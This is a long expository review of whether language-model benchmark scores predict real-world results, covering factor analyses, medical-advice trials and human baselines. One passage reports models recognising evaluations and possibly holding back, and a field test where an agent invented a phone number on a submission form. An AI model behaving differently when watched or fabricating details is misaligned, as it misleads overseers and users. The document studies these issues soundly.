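Benchmark scores predicted performance on only a few of the tasks. The significant positive correlations were concentrated in False Beliefs, which is about what follows from a person's mistaken belief, and TRIP, which is about the physical consequences of actions. A sarcasm task also had some significant positive correlations, but mainly for accuracy. On Implicature, which tests what a speaker suggests without saying it, several correlations were significantly negative for macro-F1, which gives rare and common answers equal weight.

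The benchmark rankings were not much help in choosing a model for a task. A model's rank by accuracy changed by about six places on average between a benchmark and a task, while two unrelated rankings of 23 models would differ by an average of 7.7 places. Typically, at most about one of the three best models on a benchmark was also among the three best on a task.

Gevers and Daelemans then calculated partial correlations that removed the effects of model size, model family and the control scores. Eight benchmarks and eight tasks make 64 pairs, about three of which would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone. After a correction for this, no partial correlation was significant, though some were still large, especially between HellaSwag and TRIP. Adjusting for six families, size and the controls uses up much of the information in 23 models, so the lack of significant results is not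 evidence that there is no specific connection.

Finally, they fitted a prediction to five families and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each family in turn. They compared a prediction from size and control scores with one that also used commonsense scores. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for one no better than giving every model the average score, and negative for one worse than that.

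| Task | What the model has to work out | Items | Unseen families: R² above 0 with commonsense scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | what follows from a mistaken belief | 192 | yes |
| TRIP | the physical results of actions | 100 | yes |
| Presupposition | what a sentence takes for granted | 201 | yes, but lower |
| Implicature | what a speaker suggests | 121 | macro-F1 only |
| Indirect Requests | whether a remark is a request | 64 | macro-F1 only |
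| TimeDial | which time fits a conversation | 60 | accuracy only |
| SARC7 | the type of sarcasm | 100 | no |
| CEI | what a speaker feels | 31 | no |

For accuracy on False Beliefs, the best prediction with commonsense scores had an R² of 0.48, a gain of 0.77 over the prediction from size and controls. The gain is so large partly because the R² from size and controls was about −0.28, which is worse than always predicting the mean. For TRIP, R² rose from 0.04 to 0.45. These results are slightly inflated because they are the best of several predictions for each task. Gevers and Daelemans treat them as descriptive because there are only six families.

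These gains can be consistent with the partial correlations because the two calculations treat families differently. Nine of the 23 models belong to OPT and Pythia, which date from 2022 and 2023 and have had no training to follow instructions. The other 14 date from 2024 and have had this training. Adjusting a partial correlation for family removes the gap between these groups, while a prediction for an unseen family can use it. Commonsense scores might therefore predict False Beliefs partly because they separate newer models from older ones. The controls may not capture that difference well, since small models probably do little better than guess on graduate-level science.

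If the benchmarks measured the separate kinds of common sense in their names, Social IQa should predict the social tasks best, and Physical IQA the physical ones. Across all the tasks, benchmark scores correlated less with scores on tasks of the same kind than with scores on tasks of a different kind. The physical tasks came closest to the expected pattern, though not consistently, and the social tasks showed it in only one of two comparisons.

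These results have several limits. On a task with 31 items, a model that gets half of them right has a 95% interval of nearly 18 points either way, and noise like that weakens any correlation. CEI may have had no significant correlations because it is so small, though Presupposition, the largest task, had none either. None of the models is newer than 2024 or larger than 72 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether commonsense scores separate today's leading models. The downstream tasks are multiple-choice tests, like the benchmarks, and don't measure outcomes with users. A shared format tends to make tests agree, so the weak agreement casts doubt on broad claims about common sense. The success with False Beliefs and TRIP shows only that the benchmarks predict two other tests.

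### Repaired benchmarks did not predict better

Gevers and Daelemans found no sign that removing faulty items or cues from a benchmark makes its scores more useful, although people who revise benchmarks this way usually expect it to. Three of the four revised benchmarks ranked the models much as the originals did. Most differences in how well the two versions predicted the tasks were too small to distinguish from zero, and combining both versions rarely helped.

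WinoWhat, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande that Gevers and Daelemans helped make, was the exception. It ranked the models differently but was a worse predictor, correlating with False Beliefs at only 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande. The paraphrasing may have removed a cue that also helps models with False Beliefs, or it may have made some items less clear.

Repairing a benchmark can still be worthwhile, because removing a cue that raised every model's score by a similar amount corrects the scores even though the ranking stays the same. But a benchmark maker who claims that the repaired version also better predicts performance on other tasks needs evidence beyond a lower error rate.

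### Factor models and BIG-Bench Hard

With more than a few tests, there are too many pairs to examine one at a time. A latent factor model summarises them by assuming that a few unobserved quantities, called factors, produce the correlations:

score on test i = (loading of i on factor 1 × factor 1) + (loading of i on factor 2 × factor 2) + … + error

Each model has a value for every factor, and each test has loadings, which measure how strongly its scores are related to each factor. The error covers whatever is peculiar to one test, such as odd wording. If scores are standardized and there is only one factor, two tests with loadings of 0.85 should correlate at 0.7225, the amount subtracted in the partial correlation above. A higher correlation needs a second factor or another explanation.

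If a set of tests has convergent and discriminant validity, the reasoning tests should load highly on one factor and weakly on the factor for knowledge. More often, all the tests load highly on a single factor.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argued that such a factor is mostly a proxy for model size. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which no earlier language model had beaten the average human rater. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, tracking objects as people swap them, and naming the shape that a piece of code draws.

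The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64. Kearns fitted a curve for each task that predicted a model's score from its number of parameters. After he subtracted these predictions from the scores, the average correlation fell to 0.48. An ordinary factor model of the original scores had one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Model size explained about 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

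Kearns proposed a "structured capabilities model", in which a language model's size influences the factors and the factors influence its scores along an S-shaped curve. It has two large factors instead of one dominant factor, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variance, and a third accounting for 14%. Kearns concluded that the general factor was an illusion caused by the language models' size.

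Size, at least as measured by the number of parameters, explains only part of why the tasks agree, since most of the correlation remains after the fall from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance, almost the same as in the full model. The dominant factor therefore seems to have split up because of the curve, not the adjustment for size.

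To compare predictions, Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used the scores of the weakest 80% of models on the missing task to predict those of the strongest 20%. Kearns's method had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method and 3.56 for model size alone. It beat the earlier method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the average advantage came from a single task, Temporal Sequences. A more sensitive test, a task-by-task comparison of the published errors, still gives a p-value of about 0.18. Kearns has a reasonable argument for including model size, but not yet good evidence that it improves prediction.

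All 19 tasks are multiple choice, which may account for some of the agreement between them.

### Factor analyses of newer models

Studies of more recent models also tend to find one large factor. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a public leaderboard from July 2026, with hypotheses and thresholds fixed in advance. The main analysis covered 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and some of these were the same model at different settings. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and customer service at a bank.

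The largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance. Zhu's rule for how many factors to keep compares each factor with what random numbers would produce, and only one passed. By that standard, the work benchmarks don't measure anything separate from the academic ones.

Zhu also predicted scores on each work benchmark from scores on the other 11. A plain average of the others gave an R² of 0.77, and using three factors raised it to 0.81. The improvement was reliable with the simple linear methods that fitted best, but it reversed with methods based on decision trees. The gain shows that one overall number leaves out a little of what distinguishes the models. The three factors also improved predictions for the academic benchmarks, so the gain isn't evidence that the work benchmarks have something special in common.

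The number of factors also depends on the researcher's choices. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors. Their rule for keeping factors was looser than Zhu's, and they required the factors to be uncorrelated, which tends to divide any general ability among several of them. SQuAD shared a factor with a summarisation task. MNLI shared one with MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. MNLI and QNLI, two of GLUE's inference tasks, loaded on different factors, which is a reason to doubt that "natural language inference" names one ability in these models. But with so few models and tasks, another set of models might well group the tasks differently.

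Krakauer (2026) suggested in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor has weakened since models trained to reason at length appeared. On four benchmarks, the largest component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024 on. The first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, far too few to establish a trend, and Krakauer calls the results provisional.

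Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider range of tests, including vision and computer use, and found that the largest component accounted for only about half the variance. A second component was borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks with many steps and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

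### General ability or a stand-in for scale and training

A dominant factor could mean that models have a real general ability, so that whatever improves it helps with every task. It could also mean that newer and larger models are stronger in many separate abilities because their developers worked on all of them at once. Epoch AI calls the first possibility "deep" and the second "contingent", and points out that benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

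Separate abilities can easily produce a high correlation. Suppose chess skill and translation skill are unrelated except that developers improve both every year, and that release date explains 70% of the variance in each. The two skills will then correlate at 0.70 across all models, but not at all among models released in the same month.

Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own figures. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between tests from different categories and 0.79 between tests from the same category, though its methods notes give the two figures the other way round. One of its benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two correctly. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the differences between models on the largest factor. Adjusting for date lowered that factor's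 share of the shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few models, the true change could range from a small rise to a fall of more than 30 percentage points.

These adjustments can't settle the matter, because size and date might raise scores by raising general ability. Children with more schooling read better, but removing the effect of schooling from their reading scores doesn't show that reading ability is an illusion. Conversely, the correlation left after an adjustment may come from something nobody adjusted for. For example, most language models learn from much the same internet text, and developers tune them for the same well-known benchmarks.

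Experiments would be more informative. Researchers could train a model further on one skill and see whether unrelated skills improve. They could also test models on an unusual task that no developer has prepared for, as Epoch AI suggests, though outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence that abilities are separate, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become equally strong at advanced mathematics.

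If the ability is general, the model with the best overall score is probably also a good choice for a job unlike anything in its training. If developers have to build each ability separately, the overall score is weak evidence of how well the model will do that job, and someone has to try the model on it to find out.

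## Checking whether the score predicts results in use

A benchmark's scores can agree with those of many other benchmarks and still predict poorly what happens when people use the system, because all of those benchmarks may have been run without users. Changing the source text from Wikipedia to product reviews doesn't fix this, because paid workers still write the questions and nobody needs the answers. Researchers have to compare the score with results in use, which is a test of criterion validity.

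People often settle for ecological validity, which is how closely test conditions resemble ordinary life. Researchers sometimes give up some of this resemblance for more control over the test. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on warnings about health chatbots, participants read scripted conversations. The researchers acknowledged that people might respond differently to a real chatbot.

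A test's resemblance to the job is a reason to expect it to predict results, but not a guarantee. A test can also predict well without resembling the job, as in Cronbach and Meehl's example of an employer who picks workers by their scores on a test with blocks.

### Five comparisons between test and use

Anyone can compare a test with its intended use before collecting data. Here the test consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, and the intended use is giving medical advice to the public.

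| | Exam questions | A person at home with symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the input | Exam writers, who know the answer | Someone who may not know which symptoms matter |
| What the input looks like | A complete case with answer options | A short message that leaves things out |
| Who acts on the output | Nobody; a program checks it against the key | The same person, who may misread or ignore it |
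| What counts as success | Picking the accepted option | Getting the right care in time |
| What an error costs | One mark | A needless trip to hospital, or a missed emergency |

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a prepared case and a patient's incomplete first message.

Accuracy counts all errors equally, so the last row can change which system is better. Suppose 100 people ask for advice and ten of them have an emergency. System A misses five emergencies and sends 15 other people to hospital needlessly. System B misses one and sends 19 needlessly. Both are 80% accurate. But if one missed emergency does as much harm as 20 needless trips, A's errors do as much harm as 115 needless trips (5 × 20 + 15) and B's do as much as 39 (1 × 20 + 19).

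*LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a translation system designed for different input from what people will send. A US city's emergency call centre had adopted software that translates text messages to 911 in 55 languages. Two advocates who work with immigrants tried it in their own languages, Arabic and Nepali, and both had problems. The software was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use for texting. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but local Nepali speakers text almost exclusively in Latin letters. The dispatcher usually can't read the original message and the sender never sees the translation, so neither can easily catch a mistake. The software company's representative said the goal was a faster response, but nobody was measuring whether the software achieved it.

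Court and colleagues also describe what people outside the field infer from scores. Researchers learn from experience roughly how good a translation with a given score will be. A buyer without that experience may assume that a high score means no dangerous errors remain, or that a system that "supports" 55 languages serves them all equally well. These worries are plausible, but they come from the researchers' own encounters and one call centre, not a survey. The centre's staff had received no evaluation data, so they had no scores to interpret.

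### Judged resemblance and logs of real use

Somebody's opinion that a test looks realistic or that the answers look good is the weakest evidence that a score will hold in use. Such opinions can depend on who is judging. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to questions written in the style of patients. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the chatbots, while the laypeople rated them all favourably. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. With so few raters, these findings are only suggestive, but they are a reason not to treat either group's approval as evidence that patients will act correctly.

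Written cases that resemble real requests can still expose problems. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), an earlier study described patients to ChatGPT Health and asked what care they needed. ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. These cases test the decision the user has to make, which an exam may not, but researchers still wrote the input. Most evaluations of language models in medicine have a similar limit. A review of 519 health care studies, cited in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, found that only 5% used real patient data.

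Usage logs show what people ask. *CARE-Bench* cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, which found that nearly one in five were about someone's own symptoms or condition. A benchmark maker could use such logs to check whether the test items cover the same subjects in similar proportions.

Logs are much less useful for finding out whether the advice was right. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 completed sessions on a public symptom checker. The logs recorded users' symptoms, the level of care the tool recommended and what users said they would do next. They would have to be linked to medical records to show whether users did what they said and what condition they had. Users also chose between a questionnaire and a language-model version, so any difference between the two groups might come from differences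 between the people who chose each version.

### Field tests

In a field test, researchers put the system into the setting where people will use it and follow what happens. Google's medical chatbot AMIE had good test results that largely carried over to the field. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* reports that AMIE had diagnosed more accurately than primary care physicians in 159 cases with standardised patients, who are people trained to play a patient.

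*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) then tried AMIE on real patients before their appointments at a primary care clinic. AMIE's diagnostic accuracy was high even when the researchers compared its suggestions with final diagnoses based on further tests. Its diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to the doctors'. So AMIE still diagnosed well in the clinic, but it was no longer clearly better than doctors. The earlier test had resembled the clinic in an important way, because AMIE had to get its information from a person.

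Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reported that the physicians who watched every chat never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The study had 98 patients at one hospital and no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. It also tested only one system, and showing that a higher test score brings better results in the clinic would take several systems with different scores.

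Field tests can cover work that no benchmark includes. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks can err in both directions. They can overstate ability because a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for. They can understate it because an agent may fail over something incidental, such as a CAPTCHA or a small budget. Kapoor and colleagues recommend adding "open-world evaluations", which they recognise by five features, none of them decisive:

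- the system works with live services or users
- the task would take a person days or weeks
- there are only a few tasks
- people may step in when an obstacle has nothing to do with the ability being tested
- evaluators read the record of what the system did, instead of relying on one score

Researchers had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 develop a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent lost track of its login details. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 was spent on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

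A pass-or-fail score would have recorded a success, but the logs showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form. The app also has a sound switch that does nothing.

One success in one attempt shows that the agent can do the job, but at the 95% confidence level it is consistent with any success rate above about 5%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests can't rank models and are hard to repeat. This test also ended when the app was published, so it didn't measure whether anyone found the app useful.

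### When the subject knows it is a test

Psychologists use the term "reactivity" when people change their behaviour because someone is measuring it. A learner driver, for example, may check the mirrors more often with an examiner in the car. Campbell and Stanley counted it among the threats to external validity because an effect that depends on observation may disappear when the observers leave. Reactivity can affect field tests as well as laboratory tests. A patient who knows that a doctor is reading the chat may answer more carefully than one who is alone at home.

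Similarly, language models can recognise evaluations and may change their behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues cite work on this by Anthropic, Apollo and OpenAI. Developers also describe signs of such recognition in recent system cards, the reports they publish about new models.

Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that it was being tested. They argued that this matters mainly for tests of whether a model behaves well, since an agent that completes a task has shown that it can. That is true of successes, but a failure is harder to interpret if the model might have been holding back. What an agent is told may also affect how it completes a task. Kapoor and colleagues suspected that their instructions, which said they would count avoidable requests for help, had encouraged the agent to invent the phone number.

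### A randomised trial with members of the public

Field tests without a comparison group can't show how people would have done without the system. For medical advice, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) addressed this with a randomised trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

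Each person received up to two of ten written scenarios, which described everyday life with a health problem and included irrelevant details. They had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions. Naming any condition on the list counted as correct. The researchers collected 600 responses per group.

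They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Alone: right level of care (%) | Alone: named a relevant condition (%) | With a user: mentioned a relevant condition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7 | 94.7 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 | 48.8 | 99.2 | 67.0 |
| Command R+ | 55.5 | 90.8 | 73.2 |

People using the models named a relevant condition at most 34.5% of the time. Heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* gives a figure of 47% for the control group. The trial's abstract says the groups with a model did "no better" than the control group, but they did significantly worse at naming conditions. On the level of care, the groups did not differ significantly, and about 43% of all answers were right.

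Information was lost at two points. First, users often left out symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition less often than when they were given the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and users added symptoms later in only seven of those. Second, users often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and the conditions that users finally listed were correct only slightly more often. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

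The gap between 95% and 34.5% may partly reflect the scoring. A long list has more chances of including a right answer, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. But the scoring doesn't explain the drop within the conversations or the comparison with the control group, whose answers were scored by the same rule.

The participants weren't ill, and the scenarios covered common conditions that many would have recognised. Real patients might describe their own symptoms better than somebody else's, or worse if they were frightened. The researchers collected the data in autumn 2024, so the results are weak evidence of the gap's size with current models. Follow-up questions from the model about missing symptoms might narrow it.

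### Exam questions and simulated users as predictors

Bean and colleagues checked whether a cheaper test, 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, would have predicted these results. MedQA is a widely used benchmark of licensing-exam questions. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's MedQA score was higher than its users' score for naming conditions, and in 26 it was higher than their score for choosing care. In several, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The researchers found the two sets of scores "largely uncorrelated".

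The high MedQA scores were clearly a bad guide to how well users would do. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence, because some scenarios had few matching questions. Tinnitus had six, and a score of 80% on six questions has a margin of error of roughly 32 points either way. That much noise would hide a moderate correlation. With three models, the comparison mostly tests whether MedQA scores predict which conditions users will find difficult, and it can't show whether the scores would help someone choose among many models.

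The second predictor was a simulation in which GPT-4o played the patient and talked to each model. On the five comparisons, this looks much more like real use than an exam does. But the simulated patients did much better than people, choosing the right care in 57.3% of conversations and naming a relevant condition in 60.7%. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did.

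For conditions, the simulated scores had no visible relationship with people's scores. For the level of care, Bean and colleagues called the relationship weak, based on regression slopes between 0.20 and 0.33. A slope of 0.33 means that where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, people scored 3.3 points higher on average. However, low slopes are expected when nearly all the simulated scores are 0 or 100. If people scored 60% wherever simulated patients scored 100%, and 30% wherever simulated patients scored 0%, the slope would be only 0.30, even though the simulation had separated the easy scenarios from the hard ones perfectly. The simulation may therefore identify difficult scenarios better than the slopes suggest and still estimate people's scores poorly.

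The researchers had registered their plan for the human trial in advance, but they added both of these comparisons later.

### Trials with students and clinicians

Other trials have found larger benefits, mostly with users who know some medicine. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on written cases. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which findings matter and can judge a model's suggestions, so this result doesn't contradict the one for the public. But users with medical training don't always benefit. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a small pilot trial, access to a model made teams neither faster nor more accurate in simulated emergencies. In three of the 18 scenarios,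 every team with the model chose a wrong answer.

Help from a mostly accurate model can also introduce errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions about skin problems without being told that some of the model's answers were wrong. Their accuracy rose overall, but they relied on wrong answers from the model. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registry entry *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* describes a completed trial closer to Bean and colleagues' question, since it compares laypeople using a language model with others using ordinary internet search.

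The largest of these trials, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured what happened to 9,691 real patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. It assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without a language model built into the patient records. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and judged the assisted clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate more often, with odds about 1.7 times as high.

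The quality of the treatment plans alone would have suggested a clear success, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimated risk of failure was lower with the model, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Most patients with the common illnesses seen in such clinics recover whoever treats them, so better decisions could change the results only slightly.

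### The cases in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collected 28 cases in which a measure used in testing and the results in use came apart. They sorted most of them into three patterns:

- Proxy displacement: evaluators treat something easy to measure as if it were the thing they care about. A US health algorithm used future costs to stand for medical need. At the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients.
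- Temporal collapse: evaluators mistake a short-term result for a lasting one. Mental-health chatbots reduced symptoms over two or three weeks, but the evidence for a worthwhile benefit at longer follow-up is weak and mixed.
- Distributional concealment: a good average hides failures for some groups or places. Programs that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays had learned signs of the hospital or scanner, and failed on images from elsewhere.

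These patterns are a useful checklist, and several of the cases rest on solid studies. The collection is much weaker as evidence of how often benchmarks mislead. Mondal and Bhardwaj call the gap between test and use "systematic", but they picked cases where the two diverged, so readers can't estimate from them how many benchmarks predict well. Many cases concern older software, such as hospital alarms and a score for predicting reoffending, although the paper is about generative AI. Others are gaps in the evidence rather than observed failures. For example, the complaint about tutoring software is that researchers rarely measured whether learning carried over to new problems.

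The paper's introduction says a widely used sepsis detection program missed 67% of cases, but its table describes the program's performance in outside testing as "high or reasonable". This case needs checking against the original study before anyone quotes it.

The paper's main argument is that evaluators should measure the change in what a person can do:

utility = capability after using the system − capability before

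The right baseline depends on the claim. Suppose a programmer can finish ten tasks a week alone and 14 with an assistant, but only eight alone after six months of relying on it. A company that will always provide the assistant may care mostly about the initial gain of four tasks, while a programming school should care about the loss of two in what the programmer can do alone. Mondal and Bhardwaj illustrate the idea with invented figures for a coding assistant that helps senior engineers and harms junior ones. A difference between before and after also includes whatever the person would have learned or forgotten anyway, so measuring the system's effect still requires a comparison group.

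## Comparing a model's score with a human score

Benchmark papers often print a human baseline next to the systems' scores. This is the score that a particular group of people got on the benchmark under particular conditions. Writers tend to call a system "human-level" when it matches the baseline and "superhuman" when it scores higher. Before accepting either word, a reader should find out:

- who the people were, and how many of them answered each item
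- how much training, pay and time they had
- which items they answered, and whether the system answered the same ones
- how the researchers turned the answers into a score, and whether they scored the system in the same way

The answers vary a good deal even among the best-known baselines. The table draws on Rajpurkar and colleagues for SQuAD 1.1, Nangia and Bowman's *Human vs. Muppet* (2019) for GLUE, and *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues, 2023) for BoolQ, SuperGLUE's set of yes-or-no questions.

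| | SQuAD 1.1 | GLUE | BoolQ in SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | crowdworkers | crowdworkers with at least 65% right in training | crowdworkers at or above the median in training |
| Training | none reported | 20 examples per task | 30 examples |
| Hourly pay | $9 | $17 on average | $23.75 |
| Items | the whole test set | up to 500 per task | 100 of 3,245 |
| What counts as the human answer | one person's answer | usually the majority of five | the majority of five |

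### The human score on SQuAD 1.1

Rajpurkar and colleagues calculated a human score by treating the second answer to each question as the prediction and the others as correct. Humans scored 86.8 F1 and 77.0 exact match on the test set, and 90.5 and 80.3 on the development set, so the choice of questions alone changed the human score by more than three points.

Later writers used a higher figure. A September 2017 blog post on Jia and Liang's paper gives human performance as 91.2% accuracy, although the figure is an F1 score. People scored 92.6 F1 in Jia and Liang's experiment and 95.1 F1, after practice, in Miller and colleagues' study. A system with an F1 of 90 would therefore be above or below "human performance" depending on which figure a writer chose.

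One reason for the low original figure is that people who understand a passage equally well may highlight different spans. Suppose that a question has two equally sensible answers, one shorter than the other, and that 70% of workers choose the shorter. A person's answer counts as correct if it matches at least one of two other workers' answers. Someone who chose the shorter span misses only when both of the others chose the longer, which happens 9% of the time. Someone who chose the longer span misses 49% of the time. The average exact match for people is

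0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79

A system that has learned to give the shorter span every time would match at least one of the three workers' answers 1 − 0.3³ = 97% of the time. It would beat the human score by 18 points even though everybody understood the passage. About six of those points come from having a third accepted answer to match, and the other 12 come from always giving the more common span.

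People's scores by type of answer fit this explanation. On the development set, their F1 was 95.4 when the answer was a person's name and 82.4 when it was a verb phrase, which leaves more choice about where the answer starts and ends. Other disagreements came from vague questions. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) cites a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament, to which one worker answered "Edinburgh" and two chose "Scottish Parliament building".

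The workers also had little reason to take care. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggested answering five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each. At $9 an hour, that comes to 6 cents a question.

### The headlines of January 2018

In January 2018, Microsoft and Alibaba announced that their systems had passed the human exact-match score, which by then was 82.304. Microsoft's system, submitted on 3 January, scored 82.650. Alibaba's scored 82.44 on 11 January, according to Alizila's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*. Luo Si, Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing, called this "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". Microsoft claimed only that its system matched people, but it described the ability just as broadly, with a headline about an AI that could read a document and answer questions about it "as well as a person".

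Some of the press went further. Fortune ran Bloomberg's story under the title *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). Andy Boyd of the University of Houston cites a Newsweek headline, "Robots Can Now Read Better Than Humans, Putting Millions of Jobs at Risk".

Even in Microsoft's own announcement, Linn reported that Ming Zhou, a research manager at the company, thought people were still much better at complex and nuanced language. O'Brien (2018), in *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines*, reported that when the system was asked which Carolina Panthers player had made the most interceptions, it wrongly named a player with four instead of the one with seven.

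Outside researchers mostly objected to inferring from the score that the systems could read. In a report in Valley News, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence called the systems "brittle" because small changes to a paragraph could make them fail. Stephen Merity of Salesforce called the result an "amazing achievement" but thought it "madness" to describe it as superhuman, since the systems could not signal that a paragraph didn't contain the answer. Yoav Goldberg of Bar-Ilan University, quoted by Full Fact, objected to the human score itself, saying that its purpose was "to assess the quality of the dataset, not the humans' abilities".

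A system can score higher than people on SQuAD, as the example with two spans shows, although Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, told O'Brien that no system could do better than people "because people are defining what's correct". A higher score means that the system agrees with the crowd more often than one member of the crowd does. That might come partly from making fewer careless mistakes than a hurried worker and partly from predicting which span workers prefer, but the score doesn't separate the two.

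The margins were also tiny. Microsoft's lead of 0.35 points was about 35 questions in a test set of roughly 10,000. Even if the questions were independent, this lead would be statistically significant only if the system and the person differed on fewer than about 320 questions, with one right and the other wrong. That is very unlikely, since each missed more than 1,700. The announcements support the claim that two systems matched individual crowdworkers at picking the expected span from a Wikipedia paragraph.

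### Better baselines for GLUE and SuperGLUE

For GLUE, Nangia and Bowman used a uniform method to collect new answers from crowdworkers on all nine tasks. The human average was 87.1, which systems had passed by July 2019. They called it a conservative estimate because the workers were not experts and had seen only 20 examples of each task. On CoLA, which tests judgements of grammar, the workers scored 66.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3. BigBird, the best system when Nangia and Bowman wrote, scored 65.4, one point below the crowdworkers and about six below the PhD students.

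A human score based on a majority vote tends to overstate how accurate a typical person is. If each of five people is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 94% of the time. In practice, people tend to make mistakes on the same questions, so the gain is usually smaller. Even so, a system that scores below a five-person majority may do better than most of the people who voted.

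A human baseline can also depend on how well people guess what the dataset's makers wanted. On QQP, which uses pairs of questions from Quora, crowdworkers labelled 80.4% of pairs correctly and BERT 89.3%. BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, while Nangia and Bowman could not work out concise instructions for the workers that matched the labels. When they trained BERT on only 500 pairs, it scored 75.4%, below the workers. Much of BERT's lead therefore seems to have come from learning the dataset's labelling conventions, which the workers had little chance to do.

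Nangia and Bowman also compared the scores on only the items where all five workers agreed. The human average rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, which widened the gap from 6.6 points to 10.2. They took this as a sign that unclear guidelines had lowered the human scores. But choosing items by human agreement also removes items that people find hard, so the gap might have widened even with perfect guidelines.

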